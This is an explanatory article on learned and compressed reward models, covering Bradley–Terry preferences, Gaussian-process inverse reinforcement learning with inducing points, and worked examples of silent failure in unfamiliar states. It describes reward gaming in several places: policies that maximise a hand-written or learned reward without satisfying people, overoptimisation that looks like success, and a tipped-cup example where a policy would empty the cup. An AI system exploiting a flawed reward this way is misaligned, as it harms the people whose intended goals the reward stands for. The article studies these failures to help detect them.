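# Reliability of compressed reward models in unfamiliar states

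## Learned rewards, compression and silent failure

A reward model is a function that scores a situation or a piece of behaviour, with higher scores for what people want more. Engineers fit it to human examples or judgements, then train a robot, a game-playing agent or a language model to score highly on it. A learned reward can be slow to query or awkward to store, so engineers often replace it with a compressed reward model, a smaller substitute such as its values at a few chosen points, a single linear layer, a decision tree, or a lighter network that imitates the original. Whether to trust the substitute depends mostly on how it behaves in unfamiliar states, the situations that were rare or absent in the training data, because nobody has checked its scores there.

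### Where rewards come from

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as it can. In a video game, the score works well enough as the reward. Tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no score, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a simple hand-written reward will often produce behaviour that maximises the reward without satisfying the people who wrote it.

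One remedy is to learn the reward from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is at least roughly optimal and infers a reward function that would explain it. However, a great many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, explains any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose among these rewards with a heuristic that favours the one that most sharply separates the demonstrated policy from worse ones. Demonstrations also need a demonstrator, and few people can steer a robot that has many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

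Comparisons take people less effort. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per answer. A reward model learned from the answers while a policy trained against it, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Language-model developers use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, now the policy, trains to score highly on the reward model.

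For a robot, a state is a physical configuration. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a study of robot rewards in scenes with new objects, gives the poses of the robot's joints and of the objects around it as examples. For a language model, a state here means a prompt together with a response. An unfamiliar state might be a table with an object on it that no demonstration included, or an ordinary question with an answer in a style that no rater saw.

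### The Bradley–Terry model and the missing zero

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two clips have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73 per cent chance of choosing A, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. Elo ratings predict the winner of a chess game from the gap in points in a similar way. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

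Adding the same constant c to every reward does not change the difference in the formula, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). The predicted probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same, and no number of comparisons can distinguish r from r + c. Comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not the zero point, so the value or sign of a single reward means nothing by itself.

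An exception that matters for robots arises when clips differ in length. If a clip's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, adding a constant c to every step gives a ten-step clip 10c more and an eight-step clip 8c more, so the constant no longer cancels when the two are compared. It still cancels between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons between fragments of every length, including the empty one, determine the reward of every physically possible step exactly. The proof requires infinite data and raters whose mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly, so it offers little reassurance in practice.

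The same analysis also shows that if people compare only whole episodes from the usual starting points, the data place no constraint on the reward of any step that can't be reached from those points. If someone then deploys the reward where very different states are reachable, its values will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in assumptions about unseen cases.

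The gap in the data is even wider for language models, because raters nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. The constant added to the rewards can therefore differ from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) states more generally that comparisons recover the values of a fixed set of items up to one shared constant only if a chain of recorded preferences leads from every item to every other.

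How much the lack of a common zero across prompts matters depends on how the scores are used. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, does not need one because it standardises rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt. Picking the best of several answers to one question does not need one either. A common zero is needed when pooling responses across prompts or applying any fixed cut-off, such as discarding every response that scores below zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested the pooled case. They subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which does not change rankings within a prompt, and then kept the top 30 per cent of the whole pool. Mean helpfulness in the kept set fell for all six reward models in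 their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

So the offsets carried some information about quality, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences. This was luck, because the pairwise loss does nothing to set the offsets, and the usual accuracy figure cannot detect whether they are informative. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models of 1.7 billion parameters, the version with no training on prompt averages ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (0.761 against 0.753) but selected a pool that raters scored 0.118 points lower.

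### Gaussian processes

The Bradley–Terry model does not specify what kind of function r should be. For language, r is usually a large neural network. A Gaussian process is more useful for smaller problems and for reasoning about unfamiliar states, because it gives an explicit uncertainty for every prediction.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions: pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the rewards at x and x′ go together. The standard choice is the squared exponential kernel,

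k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²),

where s² is the variance of the reward before any data arrive and ℓ is the length scale. In their textbook, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe the length scale informally as the distance one has to move before the function can change significantly. *The Kernel Cookbook*, a practitioner's guide, adds a rule of thumb: do not expect to extrapolate more than about ℓ from the data.

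Suppose that the data are n inputs with noisy reward values y. Write K for the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input, σ² for the variance of the noise, and I for the identity matrix. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at x has

mean m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

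The mean is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. The variance falls below its prior value by an amount that depends on how informative the training data are about x. For example, with one noise-free observation of reward 2, s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, the mean is 1.21 and the variance 0.63 at a distance of 1 from the observation. At a distance of 2 they are 0.27 and 0.98, so the observation has almost no effect.

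Once the kernel and its parameters are fixed, the variance v(x) depends only on where the data lie, not on the recorded rewards y, so it would be the same even if every recorded reward were wrong. Its reliability also depends on how well the kernel measures distance.

Human comparisons supply no numerical reward values y, so fitting the Gaussian process takes an extra approximation. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) presents one for a robot arm that plays mini-golf, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined, so the paper sets the reward to zero at an arbitrary point. This loses nothing, since any reward function can be shifted to satisfy it. But the modified kernel then has a variance of exactly zero at that point, with or without data nearby,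 so the error bar there reflects a convention rather than evidence about the reward.

The two variances in these formulas correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. The term v(x) estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. The term σ² represents aleatoric uncertainty, the disagreement or noise that remains however much data one collects. If a thousand raters split evenly over two jokes, another thousand will not settle the matter, but ten raters might if nobody has rated either joke. A Bradley–Terry probability of 50 per cent does not distinguish these cases, although only the unrated jokes are unfamiliar.

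The formulas require inverting an n × n matrix, where n is the number of data points. This takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², according to *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016), so doubling the data multiplies the computing time by eight. The usual solution is to choose a small set of m inducing points, inputs whose reward values stand in for the whole function, which reduces the time to one proportional to nm². With ten thousand data points and a hundred inducing points, the computation is roughly ten thousand times faster.

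### Two errors that add up

Compression adds a fresh source of error to one that was already there. Let h(x) be the reward that people intend, r(x) the full reward model and q(x) the compressed one. Then for every state

|q(x) − h(x)| ≤ |q(x) − r(x)| + |r(x) − h(x)|.

The term |q(x) − r(x)| is the compression error, and |r(x) − h(x)| is the generalisation error. Comparisons do not determine where a reward function's zero lies, so the three functions need a common zero before they can be meaningfully subtracted. Alternatively, one can apply the same inequality to the difference in reward between two states, which is what determines behaviour.

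Amin and colleagues give a simple example of generalisation error. People demonstrate to a robot that it should keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. They mean that liquids should stay away from anything water can damage, but the reward model learns to avoid laptops, so the robot may carry coffee over a camera. A compressed model that copied this reward exactly would have no compression error but would still have the same fault.

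To illustrate compression error, suppose the full model learned the correct reward, which drops steeply within a few centimetres of the laptop. The compressed model stores reward values only at points twenty centimetres apart, none of which falls inside that strip. Interpolating between these values misses the drop, so the robot takes a shortcut through the strip while carrying a full cup.

A check on either error therefore gives no information about the other. Bauer and colleagues judged their approximations by closeness to the full Gaussian process, and in a one-dimensional test one method with eight inducing points reproduced the full prediction from a hundred data points almost exactly. That is good evidence about compression error, and would be even if the data had been misleading. A large compression error also doesn't prove that the final reward is bad, because the inequality is only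 an upper bound. If the full model rates a state 2 too high and compression happens to lower the rating by 2, the compressed model is correct, but such cancellation can't be relied on.

### Silent and visible failures

An error in a reward model does harm when it reverses a preference. For example, the model might rank a scalded camera above a dry one, which would make the policy behave wrongly, and the error might go unnoticed. If the model overrates every available option by the same amount, the policy still behaves as it should.

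*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for putting error bars on reward models, offers a convenient test for silent failure. Each response gets an interval equal to its predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. A prediction is false if the response that people preferred does not get the higher reward, and confident if the two intervals do not overlap. Suppose people prefer A, but the model gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 1.6. With error bars of ±0.9, the intervals overlap widely, so the failure is visible and anyone monitoring them has reason to stop and ask a human. With error bars of ±0.2, the intervals run from 0.8 to 1.2 and from 1.4 to 1.8, so they give no warning that the model is wrong.

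A reward model fails silently when its reward is wrong enough to change which behaviour is preferred, but every monitored signal looks normal. The simplest case is a false prediction with a small error bar, where the error bar is the signal people monitor.

An example from Amin and colleagues shows how the same demonstrations can lead to both visible and silent errors. A robot learns to pack a bag for an art class from demonstrations with a paintbrush, and later meets modelling clay and a dish scrubber. If its reward model is a Gaussian process whose kernel measures visual similarity, the clay gets a reward near zero and a variance near the maximum, because it looks like nothing in the training data. The reward is wrong, but the high variance makes the error visible. The scrubber looks much like a paintbrush, so it gets a high reward and a small variance, and the robot packs it. The variance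 formula works correctly in both cases, and the fault lies in how the kernel measures similarity.

The overlap test has its own weakness when the model is a Gaussian process. The uncertainty that matters for a choice is that of the gap r(A) − r(B), whose variance is v(A) + v(B) minus twice the covariance. Two unfamiliar states that closely resemble each other can each have a wide error bar even when the model predicts, with little uncertainty, that their rewards are almost the same. If people see an important difference between the states, the separate error bars give a warning that the variance of the gap does not.

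Whether a failure is silent depends on what people monitor. If a team logs only the average reward, practically every failure is silent, and overoptimisation, in which the policy's score rises while the intended reward falls, even looks like success. Error bars reveal some of these failures, and comparison with the full model can reveal others. But counting the confident false predictions requires the human preference for every pair, which teams usually haven't collected for unfamiliar states.

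## Compressing a reward to a set of inducing points

Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL) fits the rewards at a set of inducing points directly to demonstrations, rather than fitting a full reward model and then compressing it. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, designed it for tasks where no weighted sum of the available features gives the right reward. Later Gaussian process methods that learn from demonstrations have mostly kept its main steps.

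### From demonstrations to a likelihood

The algorithm needs the states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a list of features for every state, such as the distances to nearby objects. It is also given demonstrations, which are sequences of states with the action the expert took in each, but no rewards.

To get from actions to rewards, GPIRL uses the maximum-entropy model, which describes an expert who usually chooses well but sometimes slips. For any candidate reward r, it computes

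Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ × (average of V over the states that a can lead to)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The number γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and V(s) is a smoothed version of the highest Q among the actions in s. If there are only two actions, the last line is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their Q values. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is the sum of Q − V over every recorded step.

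Adding a constant c to every reward raises every Q and every V by the same amount, c / (1 − γ). So demonstrations, like comparisons of equal-length clips, do not determine the zero point of the reward.

Levine and colleagues make the reward a function of a state's features and use a Gaussian process to represent that function. Giving each state a separate reward could maximise this likelihood, but they reject that option because the resulting table of numbers would have little structure and would be useless in a new set of states. A reward that depends on features can carry over to any state that has those features.

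### Inducing values and feature weights

In ordinary Gaussian process regression the rewards y are data. GPIRL has no recorded rewards, so it treats the rewards at the inducing points, written u, as unknowns to estimate. Let K(u,u) be the table of kernel values between inducing points and K(r,u) the table between all states and the inducing points. Given u, the mean prediction for every state is

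r = K(r,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ u.

Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, with a length scale of 1 and inducing points at 0 and 3 whose rewards are −1 and +1. The formula returns exactly −1 and +1 at those two points, about −0.48 at position 1, 0 at the midpoint and about +0.48 at position 2. The whole reward function consists of two positions, two values and the kernel's parameters.

With several features, the kernel gives each its own weight:

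k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

The number β is the prior variance, and a weight λᵢ corresponds to a length scale of 1/√λᵢ. If a feature has a large weight, a small change in it can change the reward a lot. If its weight is close to zero, the model gives the same reward to states that differ only in that feature.

GPIRL learns the values u and the kernel parameters together by maximising

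log P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK(u,u)⁻¹u − ½ log |K(u,u)| + log P(β, λ).

The first term measures how well the reward explains the expert's actions. The second penalises large values and sharp differences between nearby points. Because it pulls values towards zero, it also fixes the reward's zero point, which the demonstrations leave undetermined. The third favours simple kernels, under which the points vary together. The last is a prior on the kernel, −½ tr(K(u,u)⁻²) − Σ log(λᵢ + 1). Its first part prevents a degenerate solution in which the optimiser shrinks u together with β or the weights towards zero, sending the objective to infinity with a reward that is flat everywhere. Its second part pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

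The push towards zero also affects how the reward model scores unfamiliar states. If a feature never varied during training, the demonstrations contain no evidence about its weight, and the prior will tend to shrink it. For example, if every training scene had a dry floor, the model will probably learn to ignore wetness, and its training score will not show this.

In each iteration of fitting, the optimiser computes r for every state from the current values and weights, solves for Q and V, scores the demonstrations and then adjusts the values and weights to raise the total. Since the objective can have several peaks, Levine and colleagues run the optimiser from more than one random start.

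### Dropping the variance

Given u, a Gaussian process assigns each state a distribution of possible rewards, with covariance K(r,r) − K(r,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ K(u,r). An exact method would average the likelihood of the demonstrations over the reward functions in that distribution, but this integral has no closed form. Levine and colleagues therefore set the covariance to zero, so the algorithm evaluates the likelihood only at the mean. They argue that the most likely reward in a new state would be the mean anyway.

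That argument is reasonable for finding a policy. But the compressed reward then gives a single number for each state with no error bar, even far from every inducing point, where the number moves back toward a default. In the two-point example, the full formula gives a variance of 0.79 at the halfway position, compared with a prior variance of 1. The predicted reward of 0 there is therefore close to a guess, but it appears as reliable as the −1 and +1 at the inducing points.

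Anyone who has kept the inducing points and the kernel can recompute the covariance later, but it will be too small because the formula treats u as known, although it is estimated from a few demonstrations. Levine and colleagues list uses for the missing uncertainty as future work, including a conservative policy that avoids high-variance regions and a system that asks the expert for more demonstrations there.

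Another reason to keep only the mean is speed. Engineers can compute K(u,u)⁻¹u once and store it. Each prediction then takes one kernel value and one multiplication per inducing point. If the prediction includes the variance, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of points, according to *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026). With a thousand points, a prediction takes roughly a thousand operations for the mean alone and a million with the variance.

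### How many points, and where

GPIRL must build and invert K(u,u) at every step of the optimisation. The computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, while the computation for K(r,u) grows only linearly with the number of states. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, using all 1,024 states as inducing points makes each inversion take about 500 times as much computation as using 128. The version that uses every state is also the natural full model here, so the compression error of a smaller set is its difference from that version.

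In principle, the number of points needed depends on the reward, not on the number of states. Levine and colleagues remark that a reward with two constant regions needs only two properly placed points. That holds exactly when the relevant feature has two values, such as whether or not a state is within two cells of an object, because every state then matches one of the points. With a continuous distance, the standard kernel produces a gradual slope, as in the example above. For such cases GPIRL has a second kernel, which first passes each feature through a sigmoid with a learned centre. This enlarges differences near a threshold and shrinks those far from it.

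Placing the points properly is hard because nobody knows the regions before learning the reward. Levine and colleagues accept that in practice the points have to cover the feature space well enough for an unknown reward. They used every state on the demonstrated paths and added random states to reach the number they wanted. Their conference poster (Levine, Koltun and Popović) gives a looser requirement, saying that any set works if it covers the reward function well and that the visited states alone are often enough.

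Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, put inducing points only on the demonstrated paths. Computing a complete policy is impractical in the continuous tasks they wanted to handle, such as steering a simulated car, so their likelihood uses only the slope and curvature of the reward around each demonstration. Points elsewhere would have received almost no information. In the driving test, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h when imitating an aggressive driver, against 158.2 km/h in held-out demonstrations, but 97.5 km/h when imitating a tailgater, against the human's 115.3 km/h. They note that the method still relies on its features to extend the reward to unseen regions.

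Others pick the points at random, as Li and Burdick (2017) did in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*. Their Gaussian process stores the reward plus the discounted future value, which avoids solving a control problem at each step of training. Subtracting the discounted future value recovers the reward. But future value depends on the environment's layout, so the stored numbers, unlike a plain reward, are tied to one environment.

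A fourth approach learns the positions of the points as parameters. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the centres of clusters in the data and then moves the points while fitting the kernel. It uses several thousand points for navigation and up to ten thousand for locomotion, though for a value function rather than a reward. Learned points probably give the best fit for a given number of points. However, they move to wherever they improve the fit to the training data, so there is no reason to expect them in regions the data do not cover.

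The random extra states in the 2011 recipe therefore look like its most useful part when the reward will be used in unfamiliar states, provided they come from the states the policy might reach and not only from the training scene. Even then, an extra point helps little unless the demonstrations contain some evidence about the reward there.

### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on objectworld, a simulated grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with coloured objects. An agent can step in four directions or stay put, but 30 per cent of its actions move it in a random direction instead. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. Each object also has an inner colour, which doesn't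 affect the reward. The features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, given either as continuous numbers or as a long list of yes-or-no thresholds.

The algorithms received between 4 and 128 demonstrations of 8 steps each. To score a learned reward, the researchers found the best policy under it and measured how much less true reward that policy earned than the ideal one. They did this in the original world and in four "transfer" worlds with new random layouts, and repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward. This was a strong result in 2011, since 16 demonstrations cover at most 128 of the 1,024 cells. Methods with linear rewards did worse at every point. GPIRL also still performed well when the number of colours rose to 12, nearly all of them distractors.

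The conditions were favourable to GPIRL. A simulated expert produced the demonstrations by following the maximum-entropy policy, which GPIRL assumes when it fits the reward. Levine and colleagues also say they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods. The score compares the learned policy with the true reward, so it does not separate compression error from generalisation error.

The transfer worlds contained unfamiliar states only in a weak sense. The objects moved, but the grid size and the number of colours stayed the same. A distance on a 32 by 32 grid lies between 0 and about 44 cells in every layout, and a yes-or-no feature has the same two values everywhere. New layouts can produce new combinations of distances, but they take a feature beyond its training range only by chance. The paper claims prediction only "within the domain of the features".

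A harder test would add a third colour that matters to people but has no feature of its own, or train the model on scattered objects and test it on tight clusters. A bigger grid might be less of a problem than it sounds, because the sigmoid kernel maps distances of 40 and 80 cells to almost the same value. The model would therefore treat both as "far away", which is correct in this world.

The second test was a simulated three-lane highway. The expert drives as fast as possible, but never at more than double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL only modestly outperformed earlier methods on the highway it had trained on, but beat them by a wide margin on new ones, because their rewards explained the demonstrations through the wrong features. The training scores alone would have given little reason to prefer one reward to another. GPIRL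 also did about as well with demonstrations from people as with simulated ones, which is some evidence that its model of human mistakes is roughly accurate.

### The low rewards that demonstrations miss

Scoring a reward by the policy it produces also hides errors in the size of penalties. The policy avoids regions where the learned reward is low, so it behaves the same way whether the value there is −10 or −100.

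Demonstrations are limited in a similar way. A competent expert avoids bad states, which is evidence that their reward isn't high, but not of how low it is. If an expert is driving past a side road and turning off has a Q value 5 below that of driving on, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the expert turns off 0.7 per cent of the time. If the gap is 10, the figure is about 0.005 per cent. Each time the expert drives past, the log-likelihood difference in favour of the larger gap grows by less than 0.007, so it takes around 150 passes to reach 1. Meanwhile, for an isolated inducing point with β = 1, the penalty on u rises by 37.5 when the point's value moves from −5 to −10. The fitted reward will therefore tend to be somewhat low even if people intend it to be catastrophically low. This may do no harm until the policy has to choose between two bad options, or weigh a small chance of disaster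 against a gain.

Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, give the example of a car heading for the side of the road. Good drivers are rarely in that position, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover. Lee and colleagues add negative demonstrations, which show what not to do. Their method assigns each demonstrator a proficiency l between −1 and +1, where +1 is an expert and −1 is someone pursuing the exact reverse of the expert's reward. It multiplies the kernel between two demonstrators by cos(π|l − l′|/2). This factor is −1 between an expert and a fully negative demonstrator, so a state that the negative demonstrator seeks out gets a low reward for the expert. The factor is 0 between an expert and a demonstrator with a proficiency of 0, so neither provides information about the other.

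They tested this on a 32 by 32 objectworld with two colours. The table gives the true reward that the learned policy lost, averaged over eight runs, so lower is better. The total number of demonstrations is the same across each row.

| Demonstrations | All positive (GPIRL) | 10% negative | 30% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
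| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 320 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Negative demonstrations usually help when data are scarce, but the gain is small and uneven, and it disappears by 640 demonstrations. The paper gives no error bars for these averages, so some of the unevenness may be noise. Every other method in the comparison lost about 10 or more, so both Gaussian process methods had nearly solved the task already. The score also measures the policy, so it only slightly reflects how well a method has learned how bad the bad regions are, which is the main thing it should learn from negative demonstrations.

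### A learned layer of features

Feature weights can stretch or shrink an axis, but they can't combine several features into a new one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a test called binary world. Each cell of a grid is red or blue at random, and the features of a state are the nine colours in the surrounding 3 by 3 block. The reward is +1 if exactly four cells are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise. Changing one cell can flip the reward from +1 to −1, while two blocks that both earn +1 can differ in eight of their nine cells. A kernel that compares blocks colour by colour can therefore rate two blocks with opposite rewards as more similar than two with the same reward.

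Their solution stacks two Gaussian processes. The first turns the given features into new ones, and the second computes the reward from the new features. Each layer has its own inducing points. In the reward layer, the algorithm learns their positions from a random start. In the feature layer, they are a subset of the states.

In binary world, both the deep model and GPIRL did well in the worlds they were trained on, but the deep model was clearly better in new ones. It also scored better on objectworld, in both training and transfer. On a highway 32 car-lengths long, with 64 demonstrations, it was the least likely to speed near the police. Jin and colleagues plot these scores as curves and give no table, so the direction of the results is easier to cite than their size. The new binary worlds also tested the models on familiar material, because they draw on the same 512 possible blocks as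 the training worlds.

The deep model treats its feature layer as uncertain during training, which guards against overfitting. However, its reward layer keeps GPIRL's zero-variance assumption. For new states, the implementation uses only each layer's mean, so a user again receives a single number for each state.

### Rewards from comparisons

Comparisons avoid part of the problem with low rewards, because people can judge a clip of bad behavior without demonstrating it. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) extend their earlier work on a robot that plays mini-golf. The method keeps the uncertainty that GPIRL drops and uses it to find pairs of clips where the model can't predict the person's answer but the person should find the choice easy.

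In a study with ten people and 15 questions per method, the Gaussian process predicted 74 per cent of new answers correctly. A linear reward and a Gaussian process with randomly chosen questions each predicted 62 per cent. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear reward, which can only favour shots at the edge of the robot's range. The advantage depends on the task. In a simulated swimming task with ten features, whose true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions.

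This reward model is not sparse. Each comparison adds two clips to the kernel matrix, so 200 comparisons give a 400 by 400 matrix, and the researchers stopped there because of the computation required. They mention scalable Gaussian processes as an option beyond the scope of their paper. Inducing points would remove only some of the computation, because most of the time spent picking a question evidently goes to searching about half a million pairs of clips. Picking each question took about 83 seconds with a library of 1,000 clips, but only 0.12 seconds in a variant that fixes one of the two clips in advance.

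The choice of test clips also matters when evaluating a reward in unfamiliar states. Random actions mostly produce dull clips, in which a car shuffles back and forth or a robot never touches the object it should throw, so Bıyık and colleagues selected test clips that were well spread out in feature space. They warn that a very large test set would fill up with dull clips, and random questions would then seem as good as carefully chosen ones.

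Papers from 2025 and 2026 that store rewards at inducing points are hard to find. GPIRL is still taught, for instance in robot-learning slides by Songhwai Oh, and objectworld is still used as a benchmark. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses it to check a method for experts who want different things. New work on comparisons tends to compress in other ways. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) learns a Gaussian process reward but approximates it with random Fourier features, a fixed number of randomly chosen waves whose weights the algorithm learns. The waves extend across the whole feature space, so nobody has to decide where to put points. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) drops the Gaussian process and tracks a reward model's uncertainty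 along a few directions in its parameter space. A likely reason for the shift is that inducing points work best with a short list of good features, which many current tasks lack.

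## What an inducing-point reward returns far from its points

The predicted reward at a new state is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each inducing point. Far from every point, these values are all close to zero, so the prediction is too. Whether this default is harmful depends on how zero compares with the rewards stored at the points.

### A tipped cup

Suppose a robot carries a full cup of water, and the only feature x is the cup's tilt in units of 30 degrees. The compressed model has two inducing points. An upright cup (x = 0) has a reward of −1, because the robot loses reward for every second of work. A cup at 30 degrees (x = 1) has a reward of −2, because it also spills a little. The kernel is the squared exponential with a variance and length scale of 1.

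The kernel value between the two points is exp(−½), or about 0.607. Multiplying the stored rewards by K(u,u)⁻¹ gives one weight per point, 0.337 and −2.204, so the predicted reward at any tilt is

m(x) = 0.337 exp(−x²/2) − 2.204 exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

The table shows this mean with two versions of the variance. The exact conditional uses the variance that the Gaussian process assigns to a state given the rewards at the inducing points. The deterministic conditional sets this variance to zero, as GPIRL does.

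| Tilt x | Mean | Variance, exact conditional | Variance, deterministic conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.29 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |

A cup at 60 degrees spills more than a cup at 30, but the model gives it a higher reward. Beyond x = 2.24, the tilted cup gets a higher reward than the upright one. At x = 4 the cup is past horizontal and empty, and its reward of −0.02 is higher than the rewards of both states the model has stored, so a policy trained on this reward would do best by pouring the water out.

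With the exact conditional, the failure is visible at x = 4 because the variance has returned to the prior variance, and an interval of two standard deviations runs from −2.02 to 1.98. The deterministic conditional gives no error bar, so nothing in its output indicates the failure.

Even with the exact variance, the problem is visible only to someone who checks each state separately. The gap in reward between the empty cup (x = 4) and the slight spill (x = 1) has a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model gives the empty cup a 98 per cent chance of being better. It also gives the empty cup an 84 per cent chance of being better than the upright cup. A monitor that flags only uncertain preferences could miss both, even though the model has no information about x = 4 and nearly all of this confidence comes from the default.

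### A default that the data never chose

The mean returns to zero because the prior mean is zero. Bauer and colleagues set it to zero "without loss of generality", as most papers on Gaussian processes do. This is harmless in ordinary regression, because one can subtract the average of the data first. But a reward learned from comparisons or demonstrations has no natural zero, so the prior mean determines how unfamiliar states rank.

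For example, adding 3 to both stored rewards gives the upright cup a reward of 2 and the slight spill a reward of 1. Comparisons between the two states can't distinguish this version from the original, but the prediction at x = 4 is now −0.003, which is lower than both. Whether the empty cup ranks above or below the other two states therefore depends on an arbitrary constant that the human judgements don't determine.

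When GPIRL fits the stored values itself, its penalty on large values determines the constant added to them. If the values of the two known states differ by 1 and the demonstrations contain no evidence about other tilts, the penalty is smallest when the values are +0.5 and −0.5. The empty cup then ranks between the two states. This error is milder, but a policy that must choose between a slight spill and an empty cup will still empty the cup. Values such as −1 and −2 are more likely when a designer assigns only negative rewards, or when an engineer copies scores from a full reward model into the inducing points without first subtracting their average.

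Changing the kernel affects how fast the mean returns to the default but not where it ends up. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a zero prior mean and a Matérn kernel to learn a value function. The Matérn kernel is rougher than the squared exponential, and its correlations fade more slowly. In the cup example, it gives a mean of −0.06 at x = 4, compared with −0.02 for the squared exponential.

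### Four approximations

GPIRL took the deterministic conditional from research on sparse Gaussian process regression, where four approximations matter most. They all assume that someone has recorded noisy rewards y at n training states. For an engineer who is compressing a full reward model, its scores at n states can serve as y. All four also use the matrix

Q(a,b) = K(a,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ K(u,b),

which is the part of the covariance between states a and b that passes through the inducing points. The difference K − Q is the covariance that remains when one knows the rewards at those points.

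The subset of regressors (SoR) sets the remainder to zero everywhere, so every reward function it can represent is a sum of bumps, one centred on each inducing point. Far from the inducing points, all these functions are close to zero, so the variance almost vanishes. Even before any data arrive, the SoR variance at x = 4 is only 0.0002. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) point out in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* that this is the opposite of what one wants, since error bars should grow with distance from the training data.

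The deterministic training conditional (DTC) sets the remainder to zero only for the training states and keeps it for new ones. DTC and SoR are easy to confuse because their means are identical, but DTC's variance is larger by K − Q, which grows to the full prior variance far from the inducing points. Levine and colleagues justify GPIRL with an assumption about only the training states, so GPIRL is closer to DTC than to SoR.

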